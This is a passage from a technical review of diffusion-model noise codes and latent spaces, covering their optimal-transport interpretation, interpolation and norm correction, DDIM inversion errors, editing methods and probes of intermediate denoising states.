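Many linear codes whiten these two pixels, meaning that they turn them into two uncorrelated numbers of variance 1, and the deterministic sampler uses the one that most resembles the pixels themselves. The flow from data to noise could in principle have ended in a convenient form too, such as 0.53(x₁ + x₂) and 1.58(x₁ − x₂), which separate brightness from contrast. Instead, the sampler multiplies the pixels by Σ^(−1/2). *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) proves that exactly one whitening keeps the new coordinates as correlated as possible with the corresponding old ones,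 and for pixels of equal variance it is this multiplication.

### How close the code is to optimal transport

Khrulkov and colleagues interpret this result in terms of optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. Movement is measured here by the average squared distance, in pixel values, between a picture and its code. For the two pixels, this average is about 0.42 with the code above and at least 1.47 with codes that separate brightness from contrast, even with the best choice of order and signs. They conjectured that the deterministic code would also be optimal, at least approximately, for data that are not Gaussian.

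To test this, they generated 100 random probability densities in each of 2, 3 and 7 dimensions. Those in 2 and 3 dimensions were irregular mixtures of up to five components; those in 7 dimensions had a simpler form. For each density, they computed how it evolves under noising, drew sample points, and moved each point along the ODE to its noise code. They then compared the transport cost of this pairing with the minimum possible for the same points and codes. The largest relative difference in any test was 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is within the computer's rounding error.

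This agreement does not show that the map is accurate to 15 digits, because the test can detect an error only if swapping some of the sampled partners would lower the total transport cost. If the ODE's pairing is already the lowest-cost pairing of the sampled points, the two costs are equal apart from rounding, even if the true optimal map would send each point somewhere slightly different.

Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022) proved that the conjecture is false as an exact statement in *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*. They use Yann Brenier's theorem that a smooth map is optimal only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, is symmetric at every point. Each tiny step of the ODE meets this condition. But the complete map combines many steps, and the product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute, meaning that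 the order of multiplication does not matter. For Gaussian data, the Jacobians of the steps all commute because every step stretches along the same principal directions.

Lavenant and Santambrogio showed that if the conjecture holds for a density and all its noisy versions, then the matrix of second derivatives of the log density must commute with the Jacobian of the map at every point. They then perturbed a two-dimensional standard Gaussian very slightly, using the function x₁x₂ + x₁⁴ near the origin. At the origin, the condition requires two particular matrices to commute, and they do not. The conjecture therefore fails for this density or for one of its noisy versions. It holds for Gaussian data, for data symmetric around a centre, and in cases where the map treats each coordinate separately.

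When Khrulkov and colleagues ran their test on the counterexample, they again found only rounding error. The limits of the pairing test seem to explain this better than their own explanation, which is that the proof shows a difference at only a single point. The functions involved are smooth, so a difference at one point extends to nearby points.

An earlier paper, Tanana's *Comparison of transport map generated by heat flow interpolation* (2017), gives some idea of how large the error can be. It computes the Jacobian for a non-Gaussian density that evolves into a standard Gaussian. At one point, the two entries that would be equal for an optimal map were 0.441 and 0.467, which amounts to a local rotation of about a third of a degree. Lavenant and Santambrogio leave open how large the departure from optimality can be in general.

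For real images, Khrulkov and colleagues inverted 500 validation pictures each of cats, dogs and wild animals. The ODE's pairing of pictures with codes was again the optimal transport pairing. They say this is unsurprising because 500 points in a space of 196,608 dimensions are so far apart that the right partner is easy to find.

They also decoded the same noise with separate models trained on cats, dogs and wild animals, and the resulting animals usually had similar poses and textures. When a model that takes a class label made a rooster and a pizza from the same noise, the two pictures shared textures. These results fit the conjecture, because two pictures that are both close in pixel values to the same noise should resemble each other.

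Khrulkov and colleagues conclude that pixel distance in the code corresponds to similarity of texture and colour, but optimal transport keeps each picture close to its own code without preserving the distances between pictures. In the two-pixel example, the pictures (1.2, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.8) are both 0.28 from (1, 1), but their codes are 0.21 and 0.63 from the code of (1, 1). The code exaggerates differences along weak directions, so a slight change in fine detail can move the code further than a visible change in brightness. Khrulkov and colleagues consider squared pixel distance a poor measure for pictures and suggest that a different noising process might replace it with a distance between features.

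### A code determined by the data

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which named the probability-flow ODE, calls the noise code "uniquely identifiable". The noising process has no trainable parameters, and the ODE depends on the data only through the score. Two networks that learned the score perfectly would therefore assign the same code to the same image, even with different designs or random seeds. Learning the score perfectly would require enough data, a large enough network and accurate training.

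Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how closely real models approach this ideal in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They gave both models in each pair the same 10,000 noise samples and counted how often a copy-detection network rated the two outputs as more than 0.6 similar. Diffusion models with different architectures, training procedures and noising processes produced nearly identical images.

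The VAEs that Zhang and colleagues tested did not decode the same code into similar images. A simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the VAEs had failed to learn the data distribution, comes from Wang and colleagues. They point out that a VAE's code can be rotated freely, so two VAEs can generate the same distribution of images and still decode the same code differently. The comparison with diffusion models is also indirect, because the VAEs generated handwritten digits while the diffusion models generated small colour photographs.

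Models trained on the same few images may agree only because they have memorised those images. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training two kinds of network on separate halves of a data set of faces, with 30,000 images in each half. The same noise still gave similar faces, which resembled each other more than the nearest training image. The simple linear formula for Gaussian data, run from noise to image, predicted much of their appearance. When the team divided the data so that the halves differed in mean or variance, the models agreed much less. Agreement between independently trained models therefore depends heavily on the mean and covariance of the data.

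The agreement is weaker for fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) gave identical noisy images to pairs of models trained on separate data. At high noise, the models' predictions agreed almost perfectly. At very low noise, the predictions of models trained on up to 1,000 images pointed in nearly unrelated directions. With 10,000 images or more, the cosine similarity between the directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) did not fall below about 0.55 to 0.60.

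The data do not determine a VAE's code, even in the ideal case. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) notes that one can deform a VAE's latent space almost arbitrarily and adjust the decoder to match, without changing the distribution of images. The linear VAE with one latent is an exception, because only the sign of its code can change between runs. In a deep VAE, the third coordinate may track rotation in one run and a mixture of size and rotation in the next, so researchers must interpret each trained model separately. A finding about a diffusion model's noise code is more likely to hold for another model trained on similar data.

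### Shortest paths that decode to pixel blends

Measuring distances by change in the decoded image, rather than by latent coordinates, can make a VAE's latent space more stable. The pullback metric defines the length of a path through latent space as the total change in the decoded image along it. Stretching or rotating the latent space doesn't affect this length, provided the decoder compensates. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves that the resulting shortest-path distances are identifiable while ordinary distances between codes are not. Across 30 models trained with different random seeds, the shortest-path distances between the same 100 pairs of test images varied less than the ordinary ones.

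For a diffusion model with deterministic sampling, the same metric tells us nothing about the data. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* that every shortest path between two noise codes decodes to a straight blend of the two images, as if one picture faded into the other. The proof has four steps:

1. The length of a path in noise space is, by definition, the ordinary length of the decoded path in pixel space.
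2. No path between images A and B is shorter than the straight line (1 − s)·A + s·B, with s going from 0 to 1.
3. The sampler's map from noise to images is one-to-one and covers all of pixel space, so every blend on this line has a noise code.
4. These codes form a path whose length equals the straight-line distance between A and B, so no other path can be shorter.

This result usually doesn't apply to a VAE. Step 3 fails because the VAE's code has fewer dimensions than the image and most blends have no code. Suppose two-pixel pictures lie close to a circle of radius 1 instead of having a Gaussian distribution. A VAE with one latent can learn a decoder that only produces points on the circle. Its shortest path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) then follows an arc of length 1.57, and every picture on the way looks like the data. A diffusion model can also decode to points inside the circle, so its shortest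 path is a straight line of length 1.41. The picture at the midpoint of that line is (0.5, 0.5), which is unlike the training pictures.

Random sampling would almost never draw the noise code of (0.5, 0.5), but the pullback metric doesn't depend on probability. The theorem therefore shows only that this metric is unsuitable for diffusion models, and the noise space may still have structure. The theorem also doesn't apply to other paths between codes, such as a straight line through noise space. For real images, such a line generally decodes to a curved path through pixel space.

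### Memorylessness

With stochastic sampling, the same x_T can lead to almost any image. Karczewski and colleagues describe diffusion models as "memoryless" for this reason. Random noising makes the distribution of x_T almost the same for every image x_0, so by Bayes' rule, the distribution of x_0 given x_T is almost the same as the distribution of all images.

Suppose the two-pixel model ends at ᾱ_T = 0.0001 and the noise code is (1, 1). Deterministic sampling always turns this code into the picture (1.34, 1.34). Under stochastic sampling, the average result is (0.018, 0.018) and individual results vary almost as widely as the data, so the code carries almost no information about the picture.

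How much information x_T retains about the image depends on the noise schedule and, again, on variance. If images are Gaussian with 196,608 pixel values, each of variance 1, and overall brightness accounts for a tenth of the total variance, then with the same ᾱ_T the formula gives about 0.54 nats of remaining information about brightness. Almost no information remains about fine details.

### A geometry over state and time

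Because x_T carries so little information about the final image under stochastic sampling, a metric based on how much the distribution of images changes as x_T moves is almost zero everywhere and barely distinguishes one noise code from another. To solve this problem, Karczewski and colleagues treat the pair (x_t, t), a noisy state and its noise level, as the latent variable. Each point stands for a denoising distribution, which is the probability distribution over the clean images that could have led to x_t. The Fisher–Rao metric, which is derived from the KL divergence, defines the distance between neighbouring points by how much their denoising distributions differ.

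In the two-pixel example, the same change to x_t counts as a much smaller distance when there is more noise. At an SNR of 0.1, moving x_t by one unit counts as a distance of about 0.41 in the shared direction and 0.15 in the difference direction. At an SNR of 0.0001, these distances fall to 0.013 and 0.004.

This metric would normally be very hard to compute for images, because nobody can write down the denoising distributions. But x_t and t affect these distributions only through two simple terms, one proportional to x_0 and one to its squared length ‖x_0‖². This makes them an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient formulas. For neighbouring points on a path, the squared distance is approximately

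( η′ − η ) · ( μ′ − μ )

Here η consists of √ᾱ_t · x_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) and −SNR/2, which are both known, and μ consists of the averages of x_0 and ‖x_0‖² given x_t. The denoiser estimates the average of x_0, and its derivatives give the average of ‖x_0‖². Measuring a path therefore requires no sampling runs.

A shortest path between two images in this geometry first adds noise until the information specific to the starting image is gone, then removes noise to reach the other image. Less similar images require more noise. Karczewski and colleagues call the length of this path the Diffusion Edit Distance. Two clean images would be infinitely far apart, because each is the only possible clean version of itself, so in practice the path starts and ends at a small amount of noise.

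They tested whether this distance matches human judgement on 200 random pairs of images, 20 from each of 10 ImageNet classes. The distance had a correlation of about −7% with LPIPS, a learned measure designed to approximate perceived difference, and 53% with SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. (SSIM rises as images become more similar, so the size of that correlation is more informative than its sign.) At least on these pairs, the distance seems to follow the pixel structure that noise erases and to have almost no relation to perceived similarity.

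The geometry worked better on a problem that does not involve meaning. Karczewski and colleagues used it to find likely paths between two shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, where a good path avoids high energies. The highest energy on their paths averaged 37.4, close to the theoretical minimum of 36.4, while the best competing method averaged 42.5. Path lengths in this geometry contain useful information about the data distribution, but the image test gave no evidence that they correspond to what people notice in pictures.

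### Luo's two reasons

Luo argued that diffusion latents are not interpretable because the encoder is fixed and the latents have as many dimensions as the data. The mathematics supports the point about the encoder. Training cannot change which information random noising retains, and the data distribution alone determines the ideal result of inversion. A VAE's designer can increase β to separate the coordinates better, though reconstructions get worse. A diffusion model's loss has no such trade-off, because a denoiser that changed the code would also predict clean images less accurately.

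The size of the latents explains less of why they are hard to interpret. It rules out a compact code and makes the pullback metric fail. But because the map between pictures and noise codes is one-to-one, a code found by inversion loses no information. In the two-pixel example, x₁ + x₂ is 1.34 times the sum of the two code coordinates, so a linear probe can read the brightness from the code exactly. A full-size code can also be disentangled. The pair 0.53(x₁ + x₂) and 1.58(x₁ − x₂) has as many numbers as the picture and separates brightness from contrast.

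The flow does not recover this pair because the noise is equally strong in all directions. If we rotate every picture in the data, the noisy distributions, their scores and the noise codes all rotate too. The process therefore favors no particular axes and keeps the ones it starts with. If we described each picture by its brightness and contrast before adding noise, the code would keep those two coordinates and only rescale them. When the process starts from pixels, the code stays close to them. In latent diffusion, the process starts from the axes of the autoencoder's grid. A VAE's diagonal covariance does favor particular axes, although they are not always meaningful.

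In the Gaussian example, the map from code to picture is linear, so adding the same vector to any code changes every picture in the same way. For real images the map is nonlinear, and a vector that brightens one picture may have a different effect on another. Directions with a clear meaning may still exist around a particular noisy state, and researchers have found some using h-space.

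## Experiments that edit or blend the noise directly

If the noise code stored a picture's content in an orderly way, a code halfway between those of two portraits should decode to a face with features of both. Researchers can test this on a trained model, without changing it, by inverting two photographs, blending the resulting noise codes and running the deterministic sampler from the blend.

In *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021), Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues ran this test on an ordinary DDIM as a baseline for their own model, which adds a trained encoder. The DDIM reproduced the original portraits almost exactly at the two ends of the path. In between, the faces kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person, and the transition was not smooth.

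They suggest that the code depends heavily on pixel values because the noising formula leaves a faint copy of the picture, √ᾱ_T · x_0, in the final state. At ᾱ_T = 0.0001, this copy has only 1% of the picture's original strength, which is too weak to explain much. The deterministic sampler ties the code to the pixels much more closely, as the two-pixel example showed.

A blend can also fail for reasons unrelated to how the noise space is organised. The blended code may be unlike the inputs the denoiser was trained on, or inversion may have produced inaccurate codes.

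### The norm of an average

The norm of a code is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a standard Gaussian code with D values, the norm is almost always close to √D. Stable Diffusion's codes have 16,384 values, so their norms are about 128, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

Averaging two independent codes reduces the variance of each value from 1 to ½ and the norm to about 90.5. That is more than 50 standard deviations below the usual norm, so the denoiser has practically never seen such an input at the first step of generation. Being closer to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest, doesn't help. Bodin, Ek and Moss (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Gaussian Latents in Generative Models*, found that even the code at the peak of the density fails to produce a plausible image.

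Spherical interpolation avoids the problem by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. For codes a and b at an angle θ to each other, the point a fraction s of the way along is

( sin((1 − s)θ) · a + sin(sθ) · b ) / sin θ

Two independent noise codes with 16,384 values are nearly perpendicular, usually to within a degree. Spherical interpolation therefore gives each code a weight of about 0.71 at the midpoint, instead of the 0.5 used in linear interpolation. The squares of the two 0.71 weights add up to about 1, so the blend has about the same variance as the original codes.

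Spherical interpolation handles only two codes at a time. Bodin and colleagues proposed a correction that works for any weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_K·x_K of independent codes. Each coordinate of the sum has variance w₁² + … + w_K², so dividing the sum by the square root of that variance makes it a standard Gaussian again. For example, the plain average of 25 codes has a norm of about 25.6, and the correction multiplies it by 5. If the model's noise has a non-zero mean, the correction also adds a constant. For two perpendicular codes, the corrected blends lie on the same arc as the spherical ones but are spaced differently.

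A test of the correction on Stable Diffusion 2.1 used 1,250 pairs of inverted photographs, each pair from the same ImageNet class. A classifier recognised the correct class in 3.9% of straight-line blends, 64.6% of spherical blends and 67.4% of corrected blends. For averages of 3 to 25 photographs, the figure was 0.3% without the correction and 46.3% with it. Rescaling each average to the norm √D gave 44.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from fixing the norm. Spherical and corrected blends therefore usually stay in the class that both photographs share, but the test did not measure whether they resemble either photograph.

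A correct norm is necessary but not sufficient. Bodin and colleagues showed that a code whose values are all the same fails to produce an image even when its norm is exactly right. They recommend checking codes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a code's values with a Gaussian.

Among codes made by inverting 200 ImageNet photographs with different numbers of steps, those that passed the test tended to produce good blends. Some codes that failed the test reconstructed their own photographs well but still blended badly. At the extreme, inversion in a single step produced blends that looked like two photographs laid on top of each other. But the test ignores where each value is in the grid, so it isn't designed to detect a code whose values are Gaussian overall but arranged in the shape of the picture.

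Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee clean edits in stochastic sampling, which uses a separate noise map at every step. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, 2024) points out that infinitely many sequences of noise maps reproduce a given image perfectly, but not all of them allow such edits.

### What inversion gets wrong

Each step of DDIM inversion moves from x_{t−1} to the noisier state x_t. The exact formula requires the denoiser's noise estimate for x_t, but x_t is not yet known, so the algorithm uses the estimate for x_{t−1} instead. The error is small if the steps are small, but it carries over into every later step.

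Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, measured the effect by generating images from known noise, inverting them and comparing the recovered codes with the original noise. They divided each image into smooth areas, where neighbouring pixels are almost identical, and textured areas. Their correlation measure is the average of the 20 strongest correlations between values within small patches. The table shows their results for four of the seven models they tested, with 100 inversion steps. True noise has a correlation of about 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere.

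| Model | Correlation in recovered code | Standard deviation, smooth areas | Standard deviation, textured areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF (text to image, pixels) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| ADM-256 (ImageNet, pixels) | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| DiT (ImageNet, latent diffusion) | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (text to image, latent diffusion) | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The recovered codes vary too little, especially where the image shows a plain surface such as sky. Some also show the outline of the original object. This outline is a numerical error, but a viewer might take it as evidence that the noise space represents objects.

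To find the source of the error, Staniszewski and colleagues gave each inversion step the correct preceding state, so errors could not accumulate. In DiT, the first 10% of steps produced 60% of the total error in smooth areas and 45% elsewhere. The denoiser's noise estimates at these steps also varied too little in smooth areas. This is probably because the input to the first step is the clean image, and a smooth area such as plain sky contains no noise to estimate.

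Inversion errors damage both blending and editing. Staniszewski and colleagues generated 20,000 images, inverted them to recover their noise codes, and blended random pairs of the recovered codes with spherical interpolation. The resulting images became less realistic and less diverse towards the middle of the path. Images made by blending the original noise codes kept the same quality throughout.

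In an editing experiment, an image was inverted under the prompt that had produced it, and a new image was then generated from the recovered code with a different prompt. The results were scored with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. In DeepFloyd IF, similarity to the new prompt was 0.649 when generation started from the true noise and 0.614 when it started from the recovered code. Similarity to the old prompt was 0.273 with the true noise and 0.353 with the recovered code, so the recovered code kept the image closer to its original content.

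Their remedy is to replace the first few inversion steps with random noise, added to the image using the ordinary noising formula, and to start the inversion from the resulting low noise level. In DeepFloyd IF, replacing 2 of the 50 steps (4%) reduced the correlation from 0.64 to 0.05 and brought similarity to the new prompt back up to 0.649. In DiT, that similarity rose from 0.662 to 0.677, close to the 0.681 obtained with true noise. Blends also became more realistic and diverse. Replacing between 2% and 6% of the steps improved editing by similar amounts.

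Random noise destroys some fine detail, so the remedy makes reconstruction less accurate. In tests by Staniszewski and colleagues, the SSIM between the image and its reconstruction, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.88 to 0.85 in DeepFloyd IF and from 0.84 to 0.66 in DiT. They describe the loss as too small to notice, which fits the result for DeepFloyd IF better than the one for DiT.

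Smaller steps also reduce the error, as expected if the approximation causes it. Using 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered the correlation in DeepFloyd IF's recovered codes from 0.61 to 0.25, which is still far above the level in true noise.

The problem also affects newer models based on flow matching, a related method that learns a velocity field from noise to data. In FLUX.1, images generated from true noise scored 81.5 for similarity to the new prompt, while those generated from recovered codes scored 56.4, on a scale 100 times larger than the one above. The drop is much larger than in the older models, even though FLUX.1's recovered codes had nearly the right amount of variation.

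### Blending exact codes

Blends of the original noise codes have the right norm and no inversion error, and they decode to realistic images, so unrealistic midpoints are a failure of the method. But a realistic midpoint does not necessarily combine the content of its two endpoints. The measures that Staniszewski and colleagues used do not test this, because they compare whole collections of images rather than each blend with its endpoints.

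The loss of identity in the blended portraits is harder to blame on the method. Preechakul and colleagues interpolated the noise codes spherically, which avoids the norm problem. Inversion errors are worst in smooth areas, yet the portraits kept their background colours but not the identity of the faces. This suggests the layout of the noise space was mainly responsible, although nobody in these experiments measured identity along paths between exact codes.

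In the two-pixel model, the simplest case of that layout, the map from code to picture is linear, so any weighted sum of codes decodes to the same weighted sum of pictures, measured from the mean. The pictures (1, 1), with both pixels bright, and (1, −1), with one bright and one dark, have perpendicular codes. A straight average of the codes decodes to (1, 0), and the spherical midpoint decodes to (1.41, 0). The spherical midpoint corrects the norm and so restores the contrast, but the result is still one picture laid over the other.

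When the codes of two real images are blended, the denoiser turns the result into a plausible picture instead of a double exposure. The blend still seems to pass on mostly coarse features of the pixels, such as the arrangement of light and dark areas. Many different faces fit the same arrangement, so the sampler can easily produce a person who is in neither original.

Staniszewski and colleagues found more evidence that exact codes stay close to the pixels. They generated 2,000 images and, for each one, searched all 2,000 noise codes for the nearest in squared pixel distance. With 100 sampling steps, the nearest code was the correct one for at least 98.9% of images in all five models they tested. A weak resemblance is enough for this matching, as it was with the 500 inverted animal pictures in the previous section. When they repeated the test with codes recovered by inversion, accuracy fell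 to between 4% and 16% in the three pixel-space models, because inversion had pulled some codes towards zero, which left them close to most images.

### Directions built from codes and singular vectors

Individual directions in the noise might control something recognisable, even if paths between two codes don't blend meaning. Bodin and colleagues construct such directions from the noise codes of five sports cars. They convert the codes to five perpendicular axes and apply their norm correction to every point in the resulting space. Moving along the axes produces a range of plausible cars. Without the correction, the images are either implausible or all the same, depending on the model.

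This gives users a small set of controls, but the axes depend on the five cars they chose. Nothing in the procedure makes one axis control colour and another control shape. The prompt also specified a sports car, so the object's category did not have to come from the noise.

*Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions within a single noisy state. Each channel of a Stable Diffusion state is a 64 × 64 grid of values. Singular value decomposition writes this grid as a weighted sum of 64 patterns, each the product of a vertical and a horizontal profile. The weights are called singular values. The researchers changed these weights partway through generation and observed the effect on the final image.

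The effect depended mainly on the noise level. In a model of celebrity faces, slightly reducing the largest weights at 50–60% of the way to pure noise could change a person's gender or age. At 30–40%, this affected make-up or face shape. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changes at 70–80% altered gender, pose or background, and changes later in denoising altered details such as the texture of a belt.

These patterns are not reusable directions. Changing a weight adjusted gender and wrinkles for one noisy state but not for another. When Wang, Gao and colleagues moved a single pattern from one state to another, the associated attribute did not transfer. This is expected at high noise levels because the patterns mostly reflect the particular random draw. In a channel of pure noise, the largest of the 64 patterns accounts for only about 6% of the total squared value.

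The sampler settles layout before detail, so the order in which attributes change may reflect the sampler more than the patterns. Showing that singular vectors are special would require comparing them with random patterns of the same size at the same step.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also built an editing method from this decomposition. To make a person look younger, they generate one state at 80% noise with the prompt "A photo of a male person" and another at 50% noise with the word "young" added to the prompt. They combine the 32 strongest patterns of each and train a small network to choose the weights. The combined state replaces the first one, and generation continues with the original prompt.

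On four edits (female, male, old and young), their results matched the target text better than those of ordinary Stable Diffusion and of an editing method based on h-space. They also used LPIPS to measure how much each edit changed the picture overall, with lower scores being better for preserving identity. Their method had the lowest score for two of the four edits. For "female", it scored 0.33 against 0.07 for the h-space method, so it changed the picture much more.

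The attribute in this method comes from the second prompt. By 50% noise, the denoiser has already begun to turn that prompt into a picture, and the method transplants part of the result. Wang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that users must choose suitable pairs of states by hand and that results are sensitive to the random seed.

### Paths that follow the data

A different approach keeps the two endpoints and looks for a better route between them. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, assume that real images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space, called the data manifold. A path along this surface should pass only through plausible images. They define the length of a small step v from a noisy state x_t as

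‖ J·v ‖, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the score at x_t

This measures how much the score changes over the step. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Near the circle, the score points back towards it, and its strength grows by about 1 for every 0.01 of distance. A step of 0.02 away from the circle changes the score by about 2, while an equal step along the circle hardly changes it, so the shortest path between two points tends to follow the circle. Measuring distance through the score also avoids the earlier problem with the pullback metric, whose shortest paths all decode to pixel blends.

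Saito and Matsubara invert both images 60% of the way to pure noise, start from a spherical path, and adjust its intermediate points 500 times to reduce the squared changes in the score. The states at this noise level still contain some information about the images, so the paths connect partly noised images rather than complete noise codes.

Video provides a useful test because the correct intermediate frame is known. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was given the first and third of three consecutive frames, and the midpoint of each path between them was compared with the real second frame. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. GeodesicDiffusion is an earlier method that favours paths through regions of high probability density.

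| Video clips | Straight line | Spherical | GeodesicDiffusion | Score-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 natural scenes | 12.1 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| 56 human poses | 4.6 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 26 indoor and outdoor scenes | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

Linear interpolation has lower squared error than spherical interpolation in two of the three rows, probably because squared error favours blurry images. On LPIPS, which penalises blur more, spherical interpolation does better than linear in all three rows, and the score-based metric is again the best.

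The new metric also scored best for realism on still images, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares network features of generated and real images and is lower when these are more alike. On pairs of celebrity faces, the FID was 37.8 for spherical interpolation, 36.0 for GeodesicDiffusion and 32.5 for the new metric. On animal faces, the values were 26.1, 25.8 and 21.0.

Part of this improvement likely comes from the text prompt, because Saito and Matsubara also adjust its numerical representation for each pair. Their method reconstructed the endpoints more accurately than spherical interpolation did, and changing the path between the endpoints can't explain that. GeodesicDiffusion adjusts the prompt too, so the comparison with it is more informative. The new metric still has a clear advantage in that comparison, especially on video.

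The tests also used endpoints that were already similar. Consecutive video frames differ little, and Saito and Matsubara selected 50 pairs from each of the two face collections, all with an LPIPS distance below 0.6. It is less clear how well the paths work between very different pictures.

For each noisy state separately, the metric distinguishes changes that keep an image plausible from changes that do not. It does not show which plausible changes would alter a person's age and which would turn the head.

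## Experiments that read the noisy states during generation

An edit to a noise code shows its effect only once the sampler has finished. Researchers can also examine the noisy states during generation, without changing them, to find out how early they can recognise the picture's layout or subject. Some convert a noisy state into a viewable image. Others train a probe to predict a property of the finished image from the noisy state.

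### The noisy state and the predicted clean image

At ᾱ_t = 0.1, the noise in x_t is three times as strong as the image, so x_t looks mostly like static when displayed. Latent diffusion adds another obstacle because the autoencoder's decoder was trained to decode clean codes, not noisy ones.

The denoiser's prediction of the clean image, x̂_0, is easier to interpret than the noisy state x_t at the same step, because it starts to look like a picture while x_t still looks like static. The sampler also uses x̂_0 to build the next state, so the prediction affects the finished image.

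Because x̂_0 averages every image that could have led to x_t, it can show several outcomes at once. For example, a model drawing a route through a maze might reach a state that leaves a 70% chance of an upper route and a 30% chance of a lower one. The best prediction under squared error then shows both routes, the upper at 70% strength and the lower at 30%. As the noise falls and the upper route becomes more probable, the lower one fades. Averaging alone produces this sequence of pictures, so the sequence doesn't show that the model tried both routes and rejected one.

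The blur therefore reflects how uncertain the clean data still is. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2026) shows that the error of a perfectly trained denoiser equals the remaining variance of the clean data given x_t. In the earlier example of a number that is −1 or +1 equally often, this variance is 1 when the prediction is 0, and 0.19 when the prediction is 0.9.

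An average also hides which possibilities it combines. A grey patch may mean that the image will certainly be grey there, or that it will be either black or white. *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models* (Franzese, Martini and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that the full distribution over possible outcomes retains all the information that the states so far contain about the final image, while its average generally retains less.

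### Candidate solutions in video models

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used predicted clean videos to study diffusion models that receive a picture of a puzzle and generate a video of its solution. Their main model was VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video generator Wan2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning tasks. It uses flow matching, so its noisy state is a blend (1 − s)·x_0 + s·x_1 of the clean video code x_0 and pure noise x_1. The network predicts the velocity x_1 − x_0, and subtracting s times this velocity from the state gives the predicted clean code, which the researchers decoded at each step.

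Early predictions often showed several solutions at once. A robot took both the upper and the lower route through a maze, and a plant moved towards four different shelves. In a rotation task, an L-shaped object appeared at many angles, one on top of another. By the later steps, only one solution remained. Wang, Cai and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found such patterns in 72%. Most of the rest were simpler tasks in which the prediction went straight to one solution.

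They interpret this as exploration, with the model considering candidates and eliminating the poor ones. They argue that it is more than ordinary blur because the candidates are coherent and fit the task, and because they appear more often in the model with reasoning training than in general video generators. But neither observation rules out averaging. An average over a few sensible solutions would still be made up of sensible solutions, and reasoning training should make a model's possible outcomes fit the task better.

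A better argument for their view is that many of these puzzles have only one right answer. If every training video of a maze showed the correct route, a denoiser that could solve the maze in one step would show only that route from the beginning. Several visible routes suggest that the network has not yet found the answer. Each new state includes the previous estimate, so later steps can continue the computation. This supports the claim that the model computes its answer over many steps, but the choice between candidates could still depend largely on chance differences in the noise.

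Wang, Cai and colleagues also replaced frames with fresh noise during generation. Replacing all frames at a single step lowered the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, and the effect was largest around steps 20 to 30 of 50. Replacing one frame at every step lowered the score much less, because the network could restore that frame from its neighbours. They take this as evidence that reasoning proceeds over denoising steps and not from frame to frame. But the first intervention erases the whole video and the second only a small part of it, so we would expect a large difference even if reasoning did proceed from frame to frame.

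In another test, they averaged the activations of middle layers across three noise seeds at the first step, which raised the score to 0.716. Four seeds gave 0.729, but six gave 0.675, slightly worse than no averaging. None of these interventions acted on a visible candidate. A direct test would be to erase one of two routes from the predicted clean video, continue generation, and check whether the model still ended up with that route as often as before.

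Intermediate states can be hard to interpret even without noise. In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained a small model to turn an unsolved maze directly into a solved one, so every intermediate state is a clean image. In all 20 mazes tested, the first detected pixels of the solution appeared exactly 70% of the way through generation, and almost the whole path was present at 72%. Medeiros compares this to a sudden human insight.

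The detection method probably explains the result. The model learns to blend path pixels linearly from white to red, so 70% of the way through the process, their green and blue values have fallen to 30%. A fixed colour threshold near that value would make every path appear at the same moment. Medeiros also describes faint pink along the whole path during the first 30% of the process, which fits a gradual change.

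### Predicting the finished image from its noise code

Probes can detect patterns that people can't see. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, tested how well a neural network can predict an image's content from the noise code that produced it. They used deterministic DDIM sampling with 100 steps and generated 500,000 images each of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), plus 170,000 celebrity faces (CelebA). A fixed classifier labelled each finished image. The team then trained separate convolutional networks as probes to predict the label from the noise code or from a later state.

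Probes on the noise code averaged 60.9% accuracy for digits and 62.0% for clothing, where guessing would give 10%. They averaged 60.9% for whether a face was smiling, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels reduced accuracy to 10.0%, so the probes had not succeeded by memorising arbitrary pairings of codes and labels.

Accuracy depended strongly on how confidently the classifier had labelled the finished image:

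| Images | Classifier's confidence | Noise code | Halfway through sampling | Finished image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Highest tenth | 47.0% | 56.9% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Lowest tenth | 18.1% | 21.8% | 41.4% |
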